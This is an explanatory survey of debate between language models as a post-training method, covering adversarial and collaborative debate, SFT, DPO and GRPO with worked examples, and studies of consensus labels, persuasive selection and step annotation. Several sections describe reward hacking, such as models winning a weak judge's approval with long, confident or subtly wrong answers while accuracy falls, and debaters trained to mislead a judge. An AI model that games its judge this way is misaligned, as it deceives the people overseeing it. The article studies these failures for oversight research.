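# Debate as a training signal for language models: refining annotations, generating persuasive arguments and improving team coordination

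## What debate between language models is, and how models are post-trained

Debate between language models is a group of methods where two or more models, or several copies of one model, respond to each other's answers to the same question. A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers use debates either to get better answers from models without changing their weights, or to produce information that a model learns from. This learning is part of post-training, the stage when developers change a model's weights after pretraining on large amounts of text.

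The word "debate" refers to two different procedures. In adversarial debate, two debaters compete to convince a judge. In collaborative debate, models read one another's work and revise their own. *MADA-RL* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction but calls the collaborative kind "deliberative".

### Adversarial debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper from OpenAI, introduced the adversarial version, a game for two agents and a human judge. Both agents see a question and give their answers. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning one agent's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose faults in the other's case.

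In their example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where the judge should go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can probably settle this question about passports, even though they could not have compared every destination in the world.

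Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models. The agents play against copies of themselves, as the strongest Go programs did, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make winning play more likely. After training, the agent can give its answer without a debate. The hope is that a model trained to face rebuttals will give answers that could withstand one.

A more formal example shows how a weak judge might rule on a question it could not answer alone. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below some enormous bound, and must also give the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is false too, and Bob names that half. They repeat this with the half Bob named until a single number is left. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime. If both play perfectly, Alice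 does best by telling the truth at the start. Irving and colleagues offer such cases as analogies, since real models do not play perfectly and real questions rarely divide this neatly.

The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This needs to be tested empirically, and the answer may differ between subjects. Where the claim is false, the same training would make a debater better at misleading the judge, because debaters are rewarded only for winning the verdict. Agents might also learn honesty during training, forget how to defend themselves against dishonesty, and then start losing to it. In 2018 dialogue models were too weak to test much of this in ordinary language, and the paper's experiment used images of handwritten digits.

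### Collaborative debate

Du, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, used "debate" to mean something closer to a study group. Several copies of a model first answer a question independently. Each copy then receives the others' answers and is told to update its own, and this step repeats for a few rounds.

In one of their examples, the problem is to count the gems in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy answers 595, which is correct, and the other answers 225. After reading the correct solution, the second copy fixes the number of rubies but miscounts the emeralds and answers 560. In the next round, it also answers 595. If the copies still disagree at the end, the majority answer becomes the final one.

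The method has no judge or winner and doesn't change the models' weights. It only requires sending text to a model and reading the reply. Du and colleagues suggested that the improved answers could serve as training data, but agreement among copies of one model is weaker evidence than agreement among independent people, since the copies may share a mistake. The models were also rather "agreeable", as Du and colleagues put it, perhaps because of their earlier training.

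### Three kinds of training signal

Training a model on a debate requires turning the debate into a training signal, the information that determines how the model's weights change. The signal can be a text to imitate, a pair of texts with one marked as better, or a numerical score.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses texts to imitate. For a prompt $x$ and a target text $y$, training lowers the loss

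$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to the text $y$ after the prompt $x$. A loss is simply a quantity that training tries to make small. Since the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, lowering this loss pushes the model towards reproducing the target token by token. If the target contains a mistake, the model learns the mistake along with the rest.

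Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs. Developers had previously taken two steps to learn from people's preferences: they trained a separate reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then trained the language model to score well with it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train the language model on the pairs directly. Their method compares the model in training with a fixed reference model. For any text $y$, the ratio of the probabilities that the two models give to it is

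$$\rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

and the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred text and $y_l$ is the rejected text. The model being trained is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model with fixed weights, usually the same model before this stage of training. The positive number $\beta$ controls how closely training keeps the model to the reference. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1, and the logarithms are natural.

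In the treasure chest example, let the preferred text be a solution ending in 595, the rejected text one ending in 560, and $\beta = 0.5$. At the start the model and the reference are identical, so both ratios are 1 and their logarithms are 0. Since $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. Suppose that after some training the model gives the preferred solution twice the reference's probability and the rejected solution half the reference's probability. The bracket is now $\log 2 - \log 0.5 \approx 1.39$. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives about 0.69, $\sigma(0.69)$ is about 0.67, and the loss has fallen to about 0.41.

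Two features of DPO matter for debate data. First, it updates the model more strongly on pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. If the two changes in the example had gone the other way, the update would have been twice as large. Second, the loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so DPO makes the preferred text more likely only relative to the rejected one. The preferred text can itself become less likely, as long as the rejected text's likelihood falls further.

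In reinforcement learning the signal is a number, the reward. The model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Many of the experiments on debate use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of $G$ answers to one question, with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The advantage of answer $i$ measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

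$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

where "mean" is the group's average reward and "std" its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Suppose the model answers the treasure question four times and only one answer is right, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of $0.75/0.43 \approx 1.73$ and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.43 \approx -0.58$. Training then makes every token of the right answer more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, with a cap on the size of the step and a penalty for straying from a reference model.

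PPO, an older algorithm, compares each answer's score with the prediction of a second network, typically about as large as the model itself. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which removes the need for a second network but requires more sampling. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that large groups are common because the advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with the others in its group. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer, because there is nothing to compare when all the answers are right or all are wrong.

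Any of these methods can use the same debate. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, tried all of them on collaborative debates. If three copies of the model finish the treasure question with 595, 595 and 560, SFT would train on the two solutions ending in 595. DPO would pair each of those with the solution ending in 560. GRPO would have the model write new answers and give a reward of 1 to every one that ends in 595. All three methods treat 595 as correct because it is the consensus label, the answer that most debaters held in the last round. The procedure doesn't check this label, so if two of the three copies had settled on 560, training would have pushed the model towards 560.

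### Verifiable rewards, judges and reward hacking

GRPO works the same way wherever its numbers come from, so the source of the reward matters a great deal. The simplest source is a known answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares the model's final answer with a reference and sets

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the two are equivalent,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

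which is the form that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives. "Equivalent" is looser than "identical": Pulici and colleagues, for instance, convert mathematical answers to symbolic form first, so that a difference in notation does not count as an error.

Much of what people want from a model, such as a summary of a long document or a piece of open-ended research, has no reference answer, so a person or a model has to assess the output. In a debate, this is the judge, which reads the exchange and gives a verdict. Irving and colleagues intended the judge to be human, but because human time is expensive, they suggested training models to predict the human's verdict. Such a model could be less capable than the debaters, assuming that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

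Recent training experiments have used a language model as the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the judge is smaller and weaker than the debaters, and its weights stay fixed throughout. Alice solves a mathematics problem, Bob criticises her solution, and the judge votes eight times on whether she is right. If a fraction $r$ of the votes go to Alice, she receives a reward of $r$ and Bob receives $1-r$. Six votes out of eight would give her 0.75 and him 0.25. The judge is deliberately weak, to imitate a future in which people, or an older generation of models, have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

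Any judge makes mistakes, and reinforcement learning is good at finding them. This leads to reward hacking, in which the model raises its reward by exploiting errors in how the reward is measured, without doing the task better. For example, if a judge tends to believe long and confident solutions, a model can get a higher reward by writing longer, more confident ones, whether or not its answers improve. During training this looks like success because the reward goes up. Kenton and colleagues detect reward hacking by comparing the judge's verdicts with reference answers kept out of the debate training, and they treat a falling correlation between the two as a case of it.

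Verifiable rewards are much harder to exploit, but a program that checks only the final answer gives full reward to a correct number reached by bad reasoning. Extra terms in the reward can create further loopholes. Pulici and colleagues add a bonus for brevity, and they had to withhold it from wrong answers so that a model could not increase its reward by giving short, worthless ones.

### The earlier uses of debate in post-training

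Before 2026, researchers had put debate to work in post-training in three main ways.

- To refine annotations, the example answers on which a model trains, DebateGPT (Subramaniam and colleagues, 2024) has models debate a question and fine-tunes a single model on the improved data, as Estornell, Yao and colleagues explain in *ACC-Collab* (2024).
- To generate persuasive arguments, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Speak For Diverse People?*, built DEBATunE, in which two models argue opposite sides of a controversial topic and the closing statements become texts to imitate.
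- To improve team coordination, Estornell and colleagues built ACC-Collab, which uses DPO to train one model to answer and another to criticise, favouring the responses that make a correct final answer more likely.

The training signal in the 2018 proposal came entirely from a judge's verdict on a debate, but no such verdict decides the reward in any of the three.

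## Using a debate to answer versus using it to train

Four questions separate the methods that use debates:

- What does the method take from the debate? It can take a final answer, a whole solution, a pair of solutions or a score.
- What decides that this material is good? It may be the majority of the debaters, a known answer or a judge.
- Whose weights change?
- Does a debate still run when someone uses the model?

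Debate at inference time, when a model with fixed weights answers a user, is used only for its final answer, which is usually chosen by majority vote. Every question needs a new debate. Training on debates takes a lot of compute beforehand, but the trained model can often answer without one. A bad training signal can do more damage than a bad vote, because it can affect the model's answers to many later questions instead of just one.

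### What debate at inference time gains and costs

Du and colleagues first released their results in 2023. They mostly used three copies of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. Most debates had two rounds, one for independent answers and one for revision. They compared debate with a single answer and with a majority vote among copies that did not see one another's answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, or of legal moves in the chess task.

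| Task | Single answer | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with six two-digit numbers | 67.0 | 75.0 | 81.8 |
| Grade-school word problems (GSM8K) | 77.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 63.9 | 67.0 | 71.1 |
| Legal chess moves | 29.3 | 36.0 | 45.2 |

The margins of error are about two to five points, so the lead over voting on word problems and exam questions could be noise. In some debates, every copy started with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which a vote on the first answers could not have done. On arithmetic, accuracy kept rising as Du and colleagues added copies or rounds.

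But debate had more computation to work with. If each copy in the vote answered once, as the description implies, the vote used three model calls and the debate used six. Debaters also have to read each other's solutions. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula for the number of independent answers that would cost as many tokens as one debate:

$$k = KT + (T-1)\,K(K-1)\,r.$$

$K$ is the number of debaters, $T$ is the number of rounds, and $r$ is the share of an independent answer's tokens that the model writes, the rest being the prompt. The first term counts the answers and the second counts the reading. With a 100-token prompt and 300-token answers, $r$ is 0.75, and three debaters over two rounds use as many tokens as $6 + 6 \times 0.75 = 10.5$ independent answers.

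A fairer comparison for debate is therefore self-consistency, which samples many answers independently and takes the most common one. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) repeats the original protocol most closely, using 23 small open models. Three agents debating for three rounds averaged 91.2% on GSM8K, against 87.9% for one agent, but a vote over nine independent answers reached 91.0%. On a test of common sense, voting scored 2.3 points higher than debate. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total, nearly all of the extra ones were input, and almost all of its benefit came from the first exchange. Ferreira and colleagues connect such results with a theoretical argument that debate alone does not raise expected accuracy. They also found that long transcripts could exceed a model's input limit without warning. Fixing this moved debate from 1.8 points behind voting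 to level with it, so earlier tests may have somewhat understated debate's performance.

Other comparisons mostly gave similar results. *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models. No method clearly beat a single chain-of-thought answer, in which the model reasons step by step, in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of benchmark and model. With GPT-4o-mini, the method of Du and colleagues scored below chain of thought on MMLU (74.7% against 80.7%) but above it on competition mathematics (75.4% against 72.9%). *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave one agent and five multi-agent designs, including debate, the same budget of thinking tokens. The single agent matched or beat the others unless something impaired its use of the context.

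Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also audited nine published studies and found that multi-agent systems averaged 4.2 percentage points below baselines that sampled several answers or had matched resources. Six of the nine were sceptical audits, so this average is weak evidence about the literature as a whole.

The main result favoring debate over self-consistency, a vote among several sampled answers, comes from *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026). With Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 hard exam questions, debate reached 70.0% and self-consistency 68.7% at comparable computing time. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) points out that this gap is within the experiment's stated uncertainty. On present evidence, debate beats a single plain answer fairly often and does about as well as a vote that uses the same compute.

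Recent models may also change their answers less often during a debate than GPT-3.5 did. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had models of the GPT-5.6 generation and some open models debate questions of political and social opinion. Between 92% and 97% of final choices were the same as the initial ones. These questions have no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether debate improves accuracy. But if models change their answers as rarely when debating factual questions, labels from the last round will be almost the same as labels from a vote in the first, and the extra computation will add little for training.

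### One debate, several training signals

In a constructed example, three copies of a model are asked how many good rolls a bakery has left if it fills three trays with 14 rolls each and six rolls burn. The answer is $3 \times 14 - 6 = 36$, but leaving out the burnt rolls gives 42. Copy A starts with 36, while B and C start with 42. During the debate, A mentions the burnt rolls, B changes its answer to 36 and C stays at 42.

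A vote returns 36 to the user and discards everything else. The other uses keep more:

- **A text to imitate.** SFT uses the final solutions of A and B, subtraction included.
- **Preference pairs.** DPO pairs each of these with C's solution, whose mistake is now useful because the missing subtraction is the main difference between the texts.
- **A polished case for an assigned side.** Here the developers would change the set-up and tell one model to defend 42. It might argue that a burnt roll is still a roll, and improve the argument as its opponent attacks it. Its closing statement becomes a text to imitate, whether or not 42 is correct. This suits the controversial topics of DEBATunE better than it suits arithmetic.
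- **Credit for a helpful critique.** Suppose the debate ends at 36 in eight of ten continuations after A's remark, but in only three of ten without it. The remark has raised the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.8, and training can favour it over less helpful remarks. Someone has to know that 36 is correct in order to count the successes.

A judge's verdict on the exchange could also serve as a reward. The four questions give different answers for each use:

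| Use | Taken from the debate | What decides that it is good | Whose weights change | Debate when in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | Final answer | Majority | Nobody's | Yes |
| Imitating the consensus | Solutions | Majority | Answering model | Not needed |
| Preference pairs from the consensus | Better and worse solutions | Majority | Answering model | Not needed |
| Case for an assigned side | Closing statement | Fit with the assigned side | Arguing model | Not needed |
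| Credit for a critique | Responses that helped | Known answer | Answering model and critic | Yes |
| Reward from a verdict | Score | Judge | One or both debaters | Not needed |

A debate can also go badly. Suppose A and C start with 36 and B with 42, but B writes so confidently that A switches to 42. The debate ends with A and B at 42 and C at 36.

The vote gives the user a wrong answer but does no further harm. SFT on the consensus trains the model to write two solutions that leave out the burnt rolls. DPO raises the probability of the same two solutions relative to C's correct one, and its update is larger if the model already ranks solutions like C's higher.

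Suppose that during reinforcement learning the model writes four new answers to the question, three of them 36, which is correct, and one 42. With 42 as the consensus label, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1. GRPO then gives the same advantages as in the treasure chest example, about 1.73 for the 42 and −0.58 for each 36, so training pushes the model towards the wrong answer even though it was right three times out of four.

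The other training signals are still usable when the debate ends on the wrong answer. The argument for an assigned side doesn't depend on who won, and as long as the prompt states the side, the model learns how to argue for 42 rather than that 42 is true. Credit for a critique is still based on the known answer, so B's remark gets a low score because it talked A out of 36. A verifiable reward would also be based on the known answer, whatever the majority chose. A judge doesn't have to follow the majority, so the outcome there depends on whether C's argument about the burnt rolls is convincing.

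A developer who knows the correct answer can keep a mistaken majority from distorting the training signal, but developers often use debate because they don't know the answer.

Debaters agree on a wrong answer often enough to matter, at least in small models. In an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that five debaters ended up agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4% of exam questions, whereas five independent answers were all the same wrong answer for only 2.4%. A developer who kept only unanimous debates, hoping for cleaner data, would keep all of these errors. Preference pairs happen to exclude them, because a unanimous debate has no rejected answer to put in a pair.

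*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) studied teams made up of ten copies of a model with seven or eight billion parameters. In the worst case, the share of questions that at least one copy answered correctly was 32 percentage points higher than the share the vote got right. This is the 42, 42, 36 pattern on a larger scale. But in the debates Ferreira and colleagues ran, answers changed from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. Consensus labels can therefore be right more often than single answers, yet training on them can still strongly reinforce some errors.

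### Picking the most convincing argument

Best-of-N selection counts as inference-time debate under the four questions, though it looks a little like training. A model writes $N$ arguments, a scorer rates them, and only the highest-rated one enters the debate. This makes the debaters more persuasive, but it doesn't change any weights, and the procedure must run again for the next question.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) studied how a judge's verdicts change when debaters become more persuasive. They used reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens, which the debaters could read but the judge could not. Each question came with one right and one wrong answer, and each debater had to defend one of them. The debaters argued for three rounds, with at most 150 words per turn, and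 a tool marked which of their quotations appeared in the story. In the strongest version, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 candidates for each argument, and another copy of the model without access to the story picked the most persuasive.

For comparison, Khan and colleagues ran "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer, which is correct in half the cases. The percentages below are how often the judge chose the correct answer.

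| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48 | 54 | 76 |
| Human | 60 | 78 | 88 |

The model judges' verdicts became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. In the debates, selection helped the side with the correct answer more, probably because the story contained better quotations for it. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater on the wrong side could invent a story that fits. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the consultancy result was flawed because the model judge sided with the consultant about 90% of the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used a calibrated judge and changed the debaters' weights, and accuracy in debate still rose with persuasiveness.

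Khan and colleagues could not test whether debate improves a model's own answers, because the debaters could not choose which answer to defend. A 2026 research note by Arcadia Alignment, a group studying debate as a training method, uses selection to study that question. A proposer writes a solution, a critic attacks it, and in some versions the proposer replies. A weaker judge is then asked whether the solution is correct, and the probability that it answers "yes" becomes the proposer's score. Selection can be applied to each step separately.

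The ideal form of the game between proposer and critic picks the solution

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \min_c J(a,c),$$

where $J(a,c)$ is the judge's score for solution $a$ after critique $c$. In the bakery example, suppose the judge gives 0.8 to a fluent solution ending in 42 and 0.7 to a clumsy one ending in 36. Selection without a critic picks 42. The most damaging critique of the first solution mentions the burnt rolls and cuts its score to 0.2, while the most damaging critique of the second only gets it down to 0.6. With the critic included, selection picks 36.

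Arcadia Alignment approximated this ideal with a large pool of texts for each question: 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. If the texts in a pool of size $N$ have ranks from 1 (worst) to $N$ (best), drawing $n$ of them with replacement and keeping the best selects the text of rank $k$ with probability

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

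With $n=1$, the top solution out of 50 has a 2% chance of being selected, and with $n=10$ it has about an 18% chance. Raising $n$ therefore applies more pressure to win, and the researchers can compute the effect without generating anything new. The pool is expensive, though, at about 52,500 model calls per question, or roughly \$500 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The main experiment used Sonnet 4.6 for the debaters and the much weaker Qwen3.6-35B as judge. It covered 28 questions that Sonnet usually got wrong: programming problems from LiveCodeBench, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and formal proofs in the Lean language. The experiment measured the proposer's accuracy, meaning how often the selected solution was correct.

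Without a critic, more selection raised accuracy on the grid puzzles by about 20 points, but on the programming problems it raised the judge's approval while accuracy fell, a small case of reward hacking. Adding a critic countered this on the programming problems and the proofs. A reply from the proposer helped further on the programming problems and puzzles but reduced accuracy on the proofs. The gains on the programming problems and puzzles were larger than Sonnet achieved with extra thinking tokens alone. The broad pattern held with GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2 as debaters and with other judges.

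Selecting the most damaging critiques added almost nothing to the effect of an unselected critic. This result fits poorly with the theory behind adversarial debate, which holds that much of the benefit comes from competition between two improving players. A follow-up analysis posted with the note suggests that extra critiques help mainly when the judge's scores are averaged over them. But the confidence intervals were wide, and stronger selection did help on five of the ten programming problems.

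One of those five shows that a critique can persuade a judge even when it contains an error. The problem asks for the expected number of random steps needed to visit every point of a branching network, and the proposer's formula was wrong. In one critique, the critic failed to find a case where the formula broke, and the judge's score stayed at 0.59. In another, the critic tested a centre point with two neighbours, where the formula gives 6, and said the right value was 4. The judge's score fell to zero. The right value is 5, because one step reaches the first neighbour and reaching the other takes four more on average. The critic had found a real counterexample but miscalculated its value, and this judge had no way to check the calculation.

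Arcadia Alignment treats success under selection as necessary, but not sufficient, for reinforcement learning to work with the same debate format. Selection seems valuable as a warning because it takes little compute. If accuracy falls while the judge's approval rises with only ten draws, a training run against the same judge is likely to have trouble too. Earlier work on reward models, cited in the note, found that accuracy and reward follow similar curves under selection and reinforcement learning, and that reinforcement learning moves further along them. It is less clear whether this holds for two competing players.

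A failure under selection is weaker evidence, because selection can only choose among texts that the original model already writes. If a model produces a certain kind of argument once in 10,000 attempts, a pool of 50 has about a 0.5% chance of containing it. Reinforcement learning starts with the same odds, but each time the argument appears and wins, training makes it more likely to appear again, on this and other questions. Training could reinforce a habit of checking small cases carefully, or a stock phrase that sways the judge on every question. The critics in this experiment also worked without hidden reasoning, so they often listed several false flaws before reaching a real one. The finding that stronger critics add little applies to the critiques Sonnet 4.6 could already write under those conditions, and a trained critic might write very different ones.

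## Debate to refine annotations

An annotation is the part of a training example that shows a model what to learn, such as a worked answer, a note of which of two answers is better, or a mark beside one line of a solution. People have traditionally written annotations by hand, which is slow and expensive. A debate between models can also produce annotations or correct existing ones. The developer then trains a model on the result and no longer needs the debate.

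Debates take more computation than a single answer, though, and the debaters are often larger than the model in training. Either advantage could improve the annotations on its own. To separate their effects from that of debate, a researcher would have to annotate the same questions with a debate, with a vote among independent answers that uses as much computation as the debate, and with one debater working alone. The researcher would then train the same model on each set of annotations and compare the results. None of the main studies does all of that, but several do part of it.

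### Whole answers

As Estornell and colleagues explain, the annotation in DebateGPT is a complete answer, and the model trained on it then responds alone. To turn a debate into training data, *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025) pairs each question $x$ with the majority answer from the last round, $\hat{y}$, which replaces a human-written answer in the SFT loss. A model learns little from an answer alone about how to reach it, so *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* (2025) also stores an explanation, built from steps that at least two debaters gave or that contain new algebra.

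It is still unclear whether debate produces better answers for a model to imitate than plain sampling does. Samanta and colleagues argue that debate provides a richer signal than a single round of majority voting, but several rounds also take more compute than one. When both methods use the same number of model calls, their labels can be almost equally accurate. At the accuracies Ferreira and colleagues measured on grade-school problems, a developer who annotated 10,000 questions would get about 880 wrong labels from debate and 900 from voting, a difference that is unlikely to change a trained model much.

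However, SFT imitates the whole text of a solution, so debate could affect training in ways that label accuracy doesn't measure. A debater that has read two other solutions might write a fuller one, and a model could learn from it even where the final number is the same. On the other hand, *Multiagent Finetuning* notes that the results of debates are often similar in style and method, so the model in training sees fewer ways to solve a problem. Detecting either effect would require comparing models trained on the two kinds of data.

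### Preferences between answers

DPO needs pairs of answers with one marked as better. Arif, Farid and colleagues (2024), in *The Fellowship of the LLMs*, asked whether language models could replace the people who usually choose the better answer. They tested three arrangements: a single judge, a jury of different models that score the answers separately and then vote, and a debate. In the debate, three copies of one model play a psychologist, a critic and a member of the public and discuss what scores the answers deserve. Each then gives final scores, which count as its vote.

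They measured how well each arrangement agreed with human annotators using Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the two sides agree and $p_e$ is the share in which they would agree by chance. Suppose a model and a person each choose between two answers 100 times and agree 70 times. If both pick the first answer half the time, chance alone would give 50 agreements, so kappa is $(0.7-0.5)/(1-0.5) = 0.4$. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

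Before comparing the three arrangements, Arif and colleagues tried several ways of prompting a single judge. GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.249 when it scored each answer in a separate conversation and 0.382 when it scored both together out of ten. This change of prompt improved GPT-4o's kappa more than debate later did.

The main comparison used three sets of human preferences and six models.

| Annotator | FairEval | PandaLM-Eval | MT-Bench |
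|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0.327 | 0.688 | 0.410 |
| Best single judge | 0.389 | 0.688 | 0.410 |
| Best debate | 0.404 | 0.654 | 0.402 |
| Best jury | 0.428 | 0.673 | 0.429 |

On each dataset, the best debate was among copies of GPT-4o. It beat the best single judge only on FairEval and never beat the best jury. Across six models and three datasets, debate matched human judgments better than the same model judging alone in 7 of 18 cases, 4 of them on FairEval. Debate seems to have worsened the judgments of the smallest Llama model, whose kappa on FairEval fell from 0.206 to 0.080.

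FairEval is also the weakest of the three tests. It has only 80 examples, mostly comparisons of GPT-3.5-Turbo with the open model Vicuna-13B, and GPT-4o on its own chose the GPT answer in 50 of the 80. Arif and colleagues interpret the higher kappa after debate as a reduction in GPT-4o's bias towards its own model family. They may be right, but if chance agreement is about one half, the rise from 0.327 to 0.404 means that about three more verdicts matched the human ones.

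The juries look better in the table than they would in practice, because Arif and colleagues tried every combination of models and the table shows whichever did best on each dataset. The winner on FairEval, for instance, scored only 0.604 on PandaLM-Eval. None of the nine leading juries they list beats the GPT-4o debate on all three datasets. Juries also combine different models, while each debate used copies of a single model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of discussion from the effect of mixing models. A simple test would have been to let GPT-4o vote in the same three roles without discussion.

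GPT-4o ultimately served as the only judge for building the preference dataset because it was cheaper and more consistent. Its possible bias didn't matter because Llama and Gemma models wrote the answers. Llama-3.1-8B wrote a response, Gemma-2-9B suggested improvements, and Llama revised it, which gave three versions. GPT-4o then picked the best version as the preferred text, and the other two were the rejected texts.

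This exchange improved the answers, as judged by GPT-4o. Llama's responses beat those of Llama working alone 71.8% of the time with Gemma as reviewer, and 65.8% with Llama reviewing its own work. Much of the gain therefore came from the chance to revise. Llama might have done as well by writing several answers and having GPT-4o choose one, but Arif and colleagues did not test this. They also left training on the data to future work, so their results show how well the labels agree with people but not which labels would produce the best model.

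In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue for debate over majority voting. A majority vote can fail even when some judges have the right answer, so they propose that judges reason together and refine their verdicts. This can work, as in the bakery debate, where the only copy to start with 36 persuaded another. But debate improves labels on average only if correct judges in the minority persuade others more often than mistaken judges persuade correct ones. That wasn't reliably the case with the models that Arif and colleagues tested.

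### Single reasoning steps

A solution can reach the right answer through a bad step, or go wrong at one step after several good ones. Annotating each step gives a model more precise information than marking only the final answer, but it takes people much longer. In *Debate4MATH*, Zhang and Xiong (2025) had models debate steps from the official solutions to about 15,000 problems in GSM8K and the competition dataset MATH, and produced labels for 46,290 steps.

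For each step, one copy of Qwen2.5-14B argues that the step is correct or helpful, and another argues that it is wrong or unhelpful. They debate for two rounds, with up to 200 tokens per speech. A weaker model, LLaMA-3-8B, then picks a winner and gives a confidence between 0% and 100%. The winner's position becomes the label, and the confidence becomes the estimated probability that this label is right.

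One of their problems asks for which values of $k$ the equation

$$\frac{x}{x+1} + \frac{x}{x+2} = kx$$

has exactly two complex roots. Clearing the fractions shows that $x=0$ is always a root and that any others satisfy $kx^2 + (3k-2)x + (2k-3) = 0$. The disputed step sets $k=0$, which leaves $-2x-3=0$ and one more root, $x=-3/2$, so $k=0$ works. The second debater called the step superfluous. The judge sided with the first, at 85% confidence, because the step identifies a valid case.

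Steps from official solutions should almost all be correct, so the debates would mostly have been about whether a step was useful. When the judge marked a step as wrong or unhelpful, the label often reflected either a judgment about usefulness or a mistake by the judge. A model trained on these labels therefore gets few examples of real errors. The debater defending a step also received the problem's final answer, which a developer wouldn't have for new questions, so it's hard to say how well the procedure would annotate unchecked solutions.

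Zhang and Xiong trained LLaMA-3-8B on the labels to play all three roles in a new debate, which served as a reward model. The loss for a solution with $K$ steps is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\big],$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the label calls step $i$ correct and 0 otherwise, and $r_i$ is the score that the reward model gives it. For a step labelled correct, a score of 0.85 adds about 0.16 to the loss and a score of 0.2 adds about 1.61. The reward model then scored each step that another copy of LLaMA-3-8B wrote, while PPO adjusted that copy's weights. This makes the method a hybrid: debates annotate the data at the start, and more debates supply the reward during reinforcement learning, but the final model solves problems alone.

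Its accuracy rose from 78.8% to 83.4% on GSM8K and from 24.0% to 45.1% on a sample of 500 MATH problems. Zhang and Xiong also compared their reward model with three others on MATH. An outcome reward model scores only the final result, while a process reward model scores the individual steps. Math-Shepherd also scores steps, but its labels come from sampling rather than debate. The first column below gives the accuracy when the reward model only checks the answers of the original LLaMA-3-8B, and the second gives the accuracy after reinforcement learning.

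| Reward model | Checking answers | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | |
| Outcome | 27.4 | 28.0 |
| Process | 30.6 | 35.4 |
| Math-Shepherd | 31.9 | 42.9 |
| Debate | 25.8 | 45.1 |

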